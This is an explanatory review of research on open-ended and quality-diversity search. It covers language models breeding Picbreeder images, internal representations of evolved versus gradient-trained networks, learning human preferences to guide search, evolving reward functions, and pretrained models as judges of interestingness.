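| Gemini, a quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

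The default model came close to people in depicting recognisable things, but its images were hardly more varied than those from random selection. The comparison on semantic recall favours the model, because its prompt told it to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", which is much the same as what semantic recall measures. Picbreeder set its users no such goal.

The low coverage came from repetition. The default archives contained dozens of trivial variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. The model repeatedly branched from the same few images and rarely started afresh. Earle and colleagues compare the published ancestors of two similar cars. The human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The model's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and finally a car, so most of its steps stayed within the theme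 of cars. This is only one pair of lineages, but it fits the coverage scores.

Adding random choices during breeding made the archives more varied. When a quarter of the choices were random, coverage rose and recall held up, but higher proportions produced blurrier, less recognisable pictures. When every choice within a session was random, and the model only picked which images to branch and rated the results, recall was 0.082, compared with 0.080 for a fully random system.

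Memory had a less regular effect. The default model could see its current and previous steps. Without the previous step, it published so many duplicates that its archives were less varied than those from random choice. With ten previous steps, it scored below random choice on recall and both kinds of coverage, and filled several archives with almost photographic views of soda cans from above. Memory of the whole session brought semantic coverage back to 0.697, but this improvement could have come from an instruction that Earle and colleagues also added, which asked the model to explain how each published image differed from earlier ones.

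They also tried to imitate the variety of human users' tastes. Another model wrote 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as a searcher for the yellow of a lemon rind or a bored teenager trying to break the system, and each session used one at random. Using only ten personalities did not make the images more varied. One of the ten, a searcher for the dry red of terracotta, published many nearly identical red squares. With all 1,000, visual coverage rose to 0.665 and semantic coverage to 0.734, slightly above the human figure.

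That last score is misleading. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the images in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret, which were almost absent from the other archives. These patterns probably raised the score because Gemini wrote a different caption for each one. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that people do not see. The same model had bred the patterns and written the captions, so the measure could not reveal the model's mistakes. The gap of 0.004 between the model's score and people's is also smaller than the standard error of 0.013.

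The human figures also have limits. They come from a single archive, so they do not show how much another group of users would have differed. Picbreeder's users could also browse the whole site, and they could stop after one generation or continue for hundreds. Earle and colleagues did not ask people to judge the archives, but they suggest this as future work.

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores may understate what current models can do. But a newer model may not do better at this task. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor and kept returning to mushroom shapes. Cost is already less of an obstacle than it was with people. A run with full memory costs about $10,000 and produces about 10,000 images, or a dollar per image. Lehman and Miikkulainen paid their workers 25 cents per generation, so 20 generations of human ratings would cost $5 at that rate.

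### What the networks look like inside

Networks that draw the same picture may be organised quite differently depending on whether people or a program arrived at it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared Picbreeder's networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, adjusts all the connections to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

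Training did not work on Picbreeder's original sparse wiring, where all three attempts to learn the skull image got stuck. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted each network into a conventional layered one that performs the same calculation. They replaced its connection strengths with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps. The trained networks produced pictures that looked identical to the originals.

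Each hidden node in these networks produces one number for every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the nodes show irregular patches, and the left and right halves match only at the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed the networks one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder networks, changing one connection opens the skull's mouth, changing another makes it wink, and changing a single connection in the apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every such change distorts the picture without any clear meaning. The contrast remained when they used more conventional node functions and when they changed many connections at once in random directions.

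They call the trained kind a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the matching halves of a face, as several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps separate features apart. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce the fractured kind, even in large AI models. As a possible sign of this, they report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such improvements come from better internal organisation or simply from more examples.

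Lehman and Stanley (2026) found in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that the difference can affect later learning. They explain why with the V-shaped function y = |x|. A network that stores a single slope for both sides will change both when it trains on the right side alone, and will restore both when it trains back to the original. A network that stores the sides separately may damage the left side each time it trains on the right. They also repeatedly trained image networks on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original. The rest of the picture deteriorated much less in Picbreeder's networks than in the gradient-trained copies.

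The test suited the Picbreeder networks because their structure could easily produce the variations. Lehman and Stanley expect these networks to forget too when changes are too large or conflict with their structure. They also found that new networks forgot less when trained to imitate the Picbreeder networks' internal patterns. A network can therefore gain at least some of the benefit without a history of human selection.

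### Human choice or the search method

Kumar and colleagues changed two things at once. In Picbreeder, people chose without a fixed target, and NEAT grew the networks from tiny ones. The trained copies had a fixed target and were full-sized from the start. Other experiments combine these factors differently.

| Who or what selected | Search method | Inside the networks |
|---|---|---|
| People, no fixed target | NEAT | Symmetry appears early; single connections control features such as a mouth |
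| Vision-language model | NEAT | Most changes still leave a skull, but no connection controls a clear feature |
| Resemblance to a target image | NEAT | Larger than the originals for the simple targets |
| Resemblance to a target image | Gradient descent | Irregular patches; changes distort the picture |

The second row comes from Earle and colleagues, who examined a skull that a model had bred in their version of Picbreeder. It was less orderly than the human-bred skull but far more orderly than the gradient-trained one. This suggests that NEAT or selection without a target image accounts for part of the order, and that human choice may add the rest. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single skull, which was also cruder than the original.

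Kumar and colleagues think that the open-ended style of search may matter more than NEAT. They point to the large networks that NEAT produced in 2011 when it had a target. But network size is an indirect sign of fracture, and the similar sizes across targets suggest that it may have had another cause. Their other argument is about the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, long before anything like a skull, and later images inherited it. People tend to like symmetry, so their choices may have favoured it early. A program that selected for symmetry might do the same, but none of these experiments tested one.

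In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, that the wiring matters. They kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its nodes developed symmetrical patterns, though less cleanly than in the original. Human selection had produced that wiring, so they also started with densely connected networks and repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others. One network shrank from 5,477 connections to 343 and became visibly more orderly. The method worked only at certain network depths, which differed from picture to picture.

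To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each connection slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while their own networks scored above zero on all three pictures. The test is imperfect because a connection that has no effect on the picture also passes. However, Do and colleagues are the only group to test the hypothesis without including any of its original authors.

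Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the butterfly experiment and again found that ordinary gradient descent produced irregular patterns inside the network. They then added a second network that compresses the activity of the first into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it from them. The first network trains to minimise

total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

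where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the network has to draw the butterfly and keep its internal activity orderly. With this addition, gradient descent produced nearly the same butterfly with visibly more regular patterns inside, and no one selected anything during training.

Sheppard and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary to produce well-organised networks. They also tested the method, which adds a reward for regular patterns to the usual training, on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers start again from 0 after 96. Networks typically memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new problems. With the added reward, the typical network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with the usual training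 alone. Human selection still contributed indirectly, because Sheppard and colleagues took the idea of rewarding regular patterns from the networks that Picbreeder's users had bred.

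## Training a model of human judgement to guide the search

One person can make a few hundred judgements, and a preference model trained on them can guide a search through hundreds of thousands of candidates. Chatbot developers use the same method. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during training.

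### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a designer wants to breed pictures of chairs. A search with a preference model could go like this:

1. The program makes a few hundred chairs and shows the designer some of them in pairs.
2. The designer clicks on the better chair in each pair.
3. A neural network learns to give each chair a score that agrees with the clicks.
4. The search runs for many generations with that score as its fitness function.
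5. The program shows the designer pairs of the newest chairs, retrains the network on the answers and resumes the search.

The usual link between scores and clicks is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If two chairs have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the designer prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If design A scores 2 and design B scores 1, the predicted probability that the designer picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training adjusts the network to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the designer's choice. If the designer picks A, this loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the designer picks B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, so a choice that the network rated unlikely changes the scores more.

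Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. The model can therefore rank the chairs, but it can't show whether any of them is good. Comparisons still have an advantage over ratings. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) point out in *REvolve* that candidates improve as the search goes on, so people giving absolute ratings would have to keep adjusting their scale.

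A model trained on only a few answers predicts poorly. *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution* (2020) deals with this problem in a tool for designing video game rooms. The search starts with a hand-written fitness function and gives more weight to the model of the designer's choices as the model's confidence rises.

### Learning what people find different

MAP-Elites needs a quality score and a set of features to sort candidates by. People often can't name the features that matter to them, but they can judge similarity, for example by saying which of two chairs looks more like a third.

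Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used such answers to learn the features. The evaluator sees three items and says whether item 2 or item 3 is more like item 1. A model places each item at a point z on a map, and training moves the points until the distances agree with the answers. If the evaluator judged item 2 to be closer to item 1 than item 3 is, the *triplet loss* is

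L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here D is the distance between two points and m is a margin, the amount by which item 2 should be closer. Take a margin of 0.1:

- If item 2 is 1.0 away from item 1 and item 3 is only 0.5 away, the map contradicts the evaluator. The loss is 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.6, and training pulls item 2 closer and pushes item 3 away.
- If the distances are 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.5. The loss is therefore zero, and training leaves the points where they are.

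In these experiments the map had two dimensions, which were the axes of the MAP-Elites grid. For pictures, the model reduced 512 numbers describing each image to two. Ding and colleagues used similarity judgements only to learn the map and scored quality separately.

### Tests with simulated and human answers

Ding and colleagues first tested the method on two tasks where they already knew the right features: finding ways for a ten-jointed robotic arm to reach many different points, and finding controllers that take a robot to different places in a maze. A program answered the similarity questions by comparing the true final positions. It gave 1,000 answers for the arm, where the search tried 100,000 candidates, and 200 for the maze, where the search tried 200,000.

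The table shows the *QD score*, which adds up the fitness of the best candidate in each filled cell of a grid based on the true positions. "All found" includes every candidate the search found, and "kept" includes only those in its archive at the end. The unsupervised method, AURORA, learns features from the candidates' data without any answers. Its figure in each column is the best of four versions.

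| Source of the features | Arm, all found | Arm, kept | Maze, all found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Answers collected in four rounds | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Answers collected before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| No answers (AURORA) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The learned map guided exploration almost as well as the true positions, but it was much less useful for choosing which results to keep. In the maze, the final archive was no better than AURORA's. A user who wants the whole collection, not just one good candidate, would lose many useful results unless the program also saved everything it discarded.

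In the third task, Ding and colleagues evolved the random numbers from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture. Nobody answered questions during the search. DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images, supplied 10,000 similarity judgements instead. Another pretrained model scored how well each picture matched the prompt.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the evolved sets with the best-matching pictures from a large random sample, for 100 prompts with 50 evaluations each. They preferred the evolved set in 58.4 per cent of cases and the random one in 31.9 per cent, and judged the evolved set more diverse by 66.7 per cent to 24.8. For prompts that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock", they judged the evolved set more accurate by 52.8 per cent to 40.6. The generator often gives the car the clock's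 colour, and a more varied set is more likely to include a picture that gets both right. Ding and colleagues also report the distances between pictures, but these are weaker evidence than the votes because they come from DreamSim, the same model that guided the search.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, applied the Bradley-Terry model to similarity instead. If s₁₂ is the similarity between the points for items 1 and 2, the probability that a person finds item 2 closer to item 1 than item 3 is

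P = exp(λs₁₂) / [exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)]

where λ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the answer. The triplet loss is zero once the margin is met, but this loss never quite reaches zero, so every answer keeps some influence.

They tested the method on four simulated walking robots, using the share of time each foot touches the ground as the true description of a gait. A program, rather than people, gave all the answers, for 25,000 sets of three gaits. A person taking ten seconds over each set would need about 69 hours. Depending on the robot, the trained models ranked the three pairs in a new set correctly in 31 to 72 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. Models trained with the triplet loss on the same answers scored 31 to 61 per cent, and an unsupervised model scored 17 to 37 per cent.

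Wang and colleagues tested these models in MAP-Elites. Their own model beat the unsupervised one on all four robots and the triplet-loss one on three, but its QD score was only a third to a half of what the true features gave. They asked all their questions before the search began, so the comparison doesn't test Ding and colleagues' full method, which includes further questions during the search.

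To judge whether a model has been trained on enough answers, Ding and colleagues suggest checking how well it predicts held-out ones, since prediction and search results improved together on the arm. Wang and colleagues' results show that this check can mislead. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, a simpler version of their model ranked 35 per cent of the sets correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the full version, yet the simpler version's QD score was 60 per cent higher.

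### Evolving the reward instead of the behaviour

Each human answer has more effect when people judge the rules that train an agent. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect points from a *reward function*. Writing a reward function for "drive well" is difficult, because a poorly designed formula may reward speed and leave out comfort. Several groups therefore evolve reward functions and ask people to judge the behaviour each one produces.

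Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as short Python programs, then mutate and combine them. Each of seven generations contained 16 new reward functions, and each function was used to train a separate agent. Evaluators watched pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, chose the better one and ticked boxes to mark what was good or needed work. GPT-4 received these comments when it revised a reward function. Ten evaluators per generation each judged 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. In the driving task, the 112 agents trained for 56 million steps in total, or 40,000 steps per human comparison.

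This method needs no separate preference model. The program converts the choices into scores with the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units with an update after every comparison:

new score = old score + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An agent with 1,600 points should beat one with 1,400 about 76 per cent of the time. It gains 32 × (1 − 0.76) ≈ 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

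A new group of evaluators compared the best agents from each method at the end. The table shows their Elo scores, starting from 1,500.

| What guided the reward function | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution with human choices and comments | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| Evolution with a hand-written fitness function | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Expert design, no evolution | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

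A human driver scored 1,586. Based on the gaps between the first two rows, evaluators would prefer the human-guided agent in roughly 57 to 60 per cent of pairs. This advantage is modest, and the experiments had two runs each. It may come as much from the comments as from the choices, since the automated version received training statistics instead of comments.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reduced the human work to 49 comparisons. In each of five rounds, a person picks the best and worst of six videos, and a language model writes six new reward functions based on the two that produced those videos. On a task with a four-legged robot, this method scored 12.0 with simulated choices and 11.1 with a real person's choices. The best conventional preference-learning method scored 8.5 after 15,000 comparisons. But the language model scored 9.4 without any feedback. It had been given the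 task description and the simulator's code, so much of the reduction in comparisons came from information it had before any feedback.

Human choices mattered more when Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid robot that jumps like a person. Many of the robots left the ground by raising one leg and pushing off with the other, and a fitness function that measured height would have kept them. The volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, its successors were bending both legs and leaning forward before they jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback.

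Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had models choose the best agent and a person comment on it. They wanted an agent that could win a racing game while driving fairly. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five for training, and a vision-language model compared the resulting drivers in pairs. A Bradley-Terry model turned those comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers then watched only the top driver and wrote comments for the next round.

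All ten runs with both human comments and selection produced drivers that stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three runs did. With human comments but only one reward function per round, and therefore no selection, eight did. The human comments therefore improved fair driving more than selection did. Selection helped more with speed: three of the ten runs with both beat GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed racing agent, compared with one in ten for each of the other setups.

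Some later work still uses human comparisons, but only a few. *CLIFT* (2026) collects 100 comparisons of robot videos, uses them to select among scores proposed by a vision-language model, and trains a reusable reward model on the selected scores. Human comparisons may be unnecessary when a designer can measure success directly. *EvoNav* (2026), for example, evolves reward functions for robot navigation from measured performance. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes dividing a task into short subtasks. According to the paper, methods such as Hazra and colleagues' produce complicated reward functions because they treat the task as a whole.

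The evolution of ordinary programs has made less use of learned preferences. *EvoMaestro* describes existing systems as mostly automated pipelines that give experts few ways to steer a run. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), researchers evolving software to balance work between processors struggled to decide how much extra running time a more even balance was worth. They propose that the program show people two solutions, such as a faster one and a more balanced one, and infer from their choices how to weight speed and balance.

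### When the search leaves the judged candidates behind

A preference model can misjudge candidates that differ from those it was trained on. Suppose the designer has compared only chairs with up to four legs and usually preferred those with more. The model may then give its highest score to a chair with forty legs. Selection makes such errors worse because the search breeds from the highest-scoring candidates, including those the model overrates.

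Asking again lets people correct the mistake, and Ding and colleagues measured how much this helps in their arm and maze experiments. Both versions of their method received the same number of answers. One received them all before the search, about random candidates, while the other received a quarter at a time as the search advanced. Spreading the answers out raised the score for everything found from 54.5 to 72.5 on the arm and from 35.6 to 42.0 in the maze. The answers were simulated, so these gains are for an evaluator who is consistent and never gets tired.

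The image experiment had no such correction, since DreamSim stayed the same throughout. For one cityscape prompt, the search found day and night scenes but little variety among them. Ding and colleagues think that DreamSim had probably not learned to distinguish different-looking cities.

New answers can be slow to collect, even when few are needed. Yu and colleagues' volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while the next agents trained. Ma and colleagues tried to save training time by reusing old answers as a filter. If a new reward function agrees with P of N stored preferences, it scores

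(2P − N) / N

so agreement with 30 out of 40 gives 0.5, and agreement with half gives 0. The filter needed about 100 stored preferences before it was comfortably better than guessing, but each run collected at most 40. Ma and colleagues conclude that it probably did little for their results.

### When people disagree

Ten people who knew the racing game agreed with one another about the better driver in 78.5 per cent of comparisons. The vision-language model agreed with them 74.1 per cent of the time, so it predicted one person's opinion almost as well as another person would. A model that people train or check is unlikely to do much better than they do.

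Careless mistakes are the easier kind of disagreement to deal with, because they partly cancel out. When Ding and colleagues randomly reversed 5 per cent of the simulated answers for the robotic arm, the score for everything found hardly changed. With 20 per cent reversed, it fell from 72.5 to 62.6, which was still higher than the score from collecting perfect answers before the search. The final archive's score fell further, from 56.4 to 35.4.

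Real differences in taste don't cancel out in this way. If half of the evaluators love ornate chairs and half love plain ones, the Bradley-Terry model gives both styles the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. Separate models for different people would preserve these differences but need more answers from each person. Wang and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

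Even one person's taste can change. The room-design tool modelled a single designer, and *Designer Modeling through Design Style Clustering* (2020) reports that the model needed more stability because the designer's creative process kept changing. The paper proposes building a stable map of styles from many designers' work, which the tool can then adapt to each user.

### When an averaged taste narrows the results

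If 60 per cent of evaluators prefer plain chairs and the rest prefer ornate ones, the Bradley-Terry model scores plain chairs ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4 points higher. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring designs will then produce only plain chairs, even though 40 per cent of evaluators prefer ornate ones.

Quality-diversity search can prevent this by keeping the best ornate chair in a cell of its own. This was a large part of Ding and colleagues' motivation, and the workers' preference for the more varied pictures suggests that it can succeed. But for a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers found the evolved pictures more varied, yet more than half preferred the other set. Some said they wanted pictures that kept to the subject.

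The search method also affects how varied the results are when a learned score guides the search. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) compared evolution with picking the best of many random pictures, with the same amount of computing. On ten prompts, evolution scored slightly higher for quality, 0.18 against 0.16, and more than twice as high for diversity, 1.34 against 0.62.

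People may not judge the diversity of a set separately from its quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three evaluators rated sets of five stories. One method's stories scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and the evaluators also rated their diversity lower, relative to other methods, than an automated measure did. This may be because people hesitate to call a set of bad stories diverse. If so, a map learned from similarity judgements may partly reflect quality, especially early in a search, when most candidates are poor.

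Selection also can't restore variety that the generator doesn't supply. Ma and colleagues found that their language model's reward functions were nearly identical once they had adjusted the weights on the components, with a correlation close to 1. Yu and colleagues report that their results depended on how varied the first reward functions were, and they had no way to ensure that variety beyond relying on the language model.

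## Pretrained AI models as substitutes for human judges

Training a preference model requires people to judge candidates from the search. Some researchers think that a large model trained on people's writing about what interests and bores them, or on captioned pictures, may already have learned enough to select candidates without new human judgments. Most experiments have tested something narrower, such as whether a model can tell a new task from a repeat of an old one.

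### An image classifier as judge

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune introduced the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures and used an image classifier to judge them. The classifier was a neural network that gave each picture a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "strawberry" or "television". Cully and Demiris (2018), in *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors*, explain that the labels served as the categories of a quality-diversity search and the classifier's confidence as the fitness function. If the classifier gave the best strawberry picture so far a confidence of 40 per cent and a mutated picture 55 per cent, the mutated picture replaced it. Nobody had to define what a good strawberry picture looked like, because the classifier had learned from photographs that people had labelled.

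The search produced pictures that looked like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that evolved pictures could also get high confidence scores when people could not recognise anything in them. The method was also limited to a fixed list of categories, and a picture can be easy to recognise without being interesting. A language model removes the fixed list, because a researcher can ask it about anything that can be described in a sentence.

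### Choosing what an agent should practise

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to select tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error. A rich simulated world offers endless tasks, most of them too hard for a beginner. A common remedy is to practise the tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. OMNI measures this as

learning progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

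where p_recent is a moving average of the agent's success rate, p_gradual is a slower average of the same thing, and f enlarges differences at low success rates. The measure ignores tasks at which the agent always fails, but it can't tell a worthwhile task from a trivial one. An agent could go on improving at laying out cutlery in slightly different patterns.

OMNI uses the language model to handle that second problem. The model's prompt contains a description of the world, a list of the tasks that the agent already does well, a few worked examples and the goal of learning as many "interestingly different" skills as possible. The model then labels each of the other tasks interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.2, and collecting seven and eight pieces of wood have weights of 0.3 each. Based on learning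 progress alone, the agent practises the pickaxe 0.2 / 0.8 = 25 per cent of the time. If the model labels both wood tasks boring, their weights fall to 0.0003 each and the pickaxe's share rises to 99.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They also used a simulated kitchen and BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate was at least 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, or over 60 per cent in the kitchen.

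| How the next task was chosen | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

Without the judge, the agent learned about a third fewer interesting tasks in Crafter and half as many tasks overall in BabyAI. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with those of an oracle that always gave the intended answer, the results hardly changed.

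The intended answer, however, was the researchers' own division of the tasks into interesting and boring. In Crafter the boring tasks were repeats by design, so the near-match with the oracle is good evidence that GPT-3 could spot repetition but weak evidence that it could judge what is interesting. The model also helped in further tests that replaced the repeats with other forms of redundancy, either combinations of known tasks or the same task in different words ("gather wood" for "collect wood").

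The kitchen has no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 wrote them, along with code that checks whether the agent has succeeded. When GPT-4 was told that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple, it proposed picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. The two other methods drew tasks at random, and most of those tasks were too hard. Much of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 may therefore come from GPT-4's ability to propose tasks that are feasible in a kitchen.

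### Writing the world as well as the task

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models also program the world in which each task takes place. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random task from an archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and within reach.
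3. Another call to a model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the world, gives the rewards and tests for success. If it doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A second judge compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of the agent that solved the most similar one.
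6. If the agent passes the success test, the task joins the archive as solved. If it fails, the model revises the world or the rewards, and after a set number of attempts the task joins the archive as a failure.

The system builds new tasks from those that agents have learned. In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box. Agents in that run learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected only one, so most of the selection probably came from the prompt that asks for interesting tasks.

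Faldor and colleagues removed the judge by deleting the request for interesting tasks and skipping the second check. The resulting tasks covered significantly less of a map based on task descriptions and code than the full system's tasks did. Removing the archive instead had the same effect. The full system also produced more tasks that were suitably difficult, eventually solved and interesting. This second comparison is partly circular, because a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting.

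In a study of the system, fifty people judged whether an agent had completed its task, but not whether the task was interesting. Their judgements matched the automatic test 72.7 per cent of the time. The disagreements matter for the search because a task wrongly marked as solved becomes a stepping stone for harder ones. The researchers had wanted a vision-language model to judge success from snapshots of the robot, but the models of the time were too inaccurate.

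### Sorting and scoring stories

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, asked people whether they agreed with the AI judge's assessments. Their method is a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write, score and classify the texts. To produce a new text, the program puts a few existing ones into a prompt and has the model continue with another of the same kind. It then asks a model whether the result is a good text on the required topic, yes or no, and computes a quality score from the probabilities of the two answers. A similar question, such as whether a story is romance or horror, is used to place the text in one of 20 bins. The bins are narrower near the ends of the scale because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not match equal steps in how the stories read.

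Bradley and colleagues evolved short stories about a spy and a politician, and opinions about eating vegetables. The AI judge scored their method clearly above every alternative. Six co-authors and colleagues then read 140 texts from 28 experiments without knowing where each came from. Two of them rated each text from 1 to 5 and put it in one of three categories, for example romance, horror or neither.

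The two evaluators chose the same category 73 per cent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with an individual evaluator equally often, so it was about as good as a second reader at sorting texts into familiar kinds. When the two evaluators agreed, the judge matched them in 82 per cent of cases, and in 95 per cent if they had also avoided the neutral category.

Its quality scores were less reliable. Human ratings rose with the judge's scores over most of the range, but between 0.995 and 1 the relationship disappeared. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts contained phrasings that the model scored highly and people did not. The ratings for whole methods, each based on 15 texts, are consistent with this.

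| How the texts were made | Quality and diversity, scored by people | Average human rating | AI category matched a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| One fixed prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Selection for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Evolution without selection | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |

The large advantage in the AI judge's scores almost vanished when people scored the texts. Repeating a prompt with three hand-written examples produced texts that people rated higher on average and nearly as varied. Evolving texts from earlier model-written texts seems to have lowered their quality, and selection by the AI judge recovered only part of the loss.

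When the search started from texts that the model wrote without the hand-written examples, the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. The judge's scores stayed comparable, so they did not reflect a decline that a human reader would have noticed.

Bradley and colleagues also tried a cruder judge, which scored each text by its similarity to a description of the topic. This did even worse, as the search produced texts that nearly copied the description. A more capable judge may thus be harder to exploit, although their experiment with GPT-4 can't confirm this. In that experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and rated poems, and evolution reached a combined score of 130, compared with 76 for poems written independently. But when they told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, writing new poems from scratch did about as well as evolving them.

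People also had to specify which kinds of variety to look for. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of them neglected the other character and the relationship between the two, which a writer would care about.

### Searching for lifelike worlds

Language models judge descriptions and code well, but the interesting part of a simulated world is often how it looks as it runs. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet. CLIP gives a photograph of a caterpillar and the words "a caterpillar" similar lists of numbers. Write sim for the similarity of two such lists. The method, ASAL, then offers three kinds of search:

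- *Target search* maximises sim(picture, prompt) and so looks for a world that comes to resemble a description.
- *Open-ended search* looks for a world that keeps changing. It compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same world, averages these similarities and selects for a low result.
- *Illumination* looks for a collection of worlds in which each differs as much as possible from its nearest neighbour.

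The second is close to novelty search with a single neighbour, except that CLIP supplies the description of behaviour. If a world's third picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the first and 0.9 to the second, it contributes 0.9. A world that freezes or repeats itself exactly contributes 1, the worst possible value, at every later step.

Kumar and colleagues applied this score to grids of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Each rule consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough to test them all. Conway's Game of Life, the rule that people have studied most for its endless variety, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging but imprecise, since the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules. Target search with the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells" found a rule under which a cell copies itself. Illumination found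 unfamiliar cell-like forms in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life.

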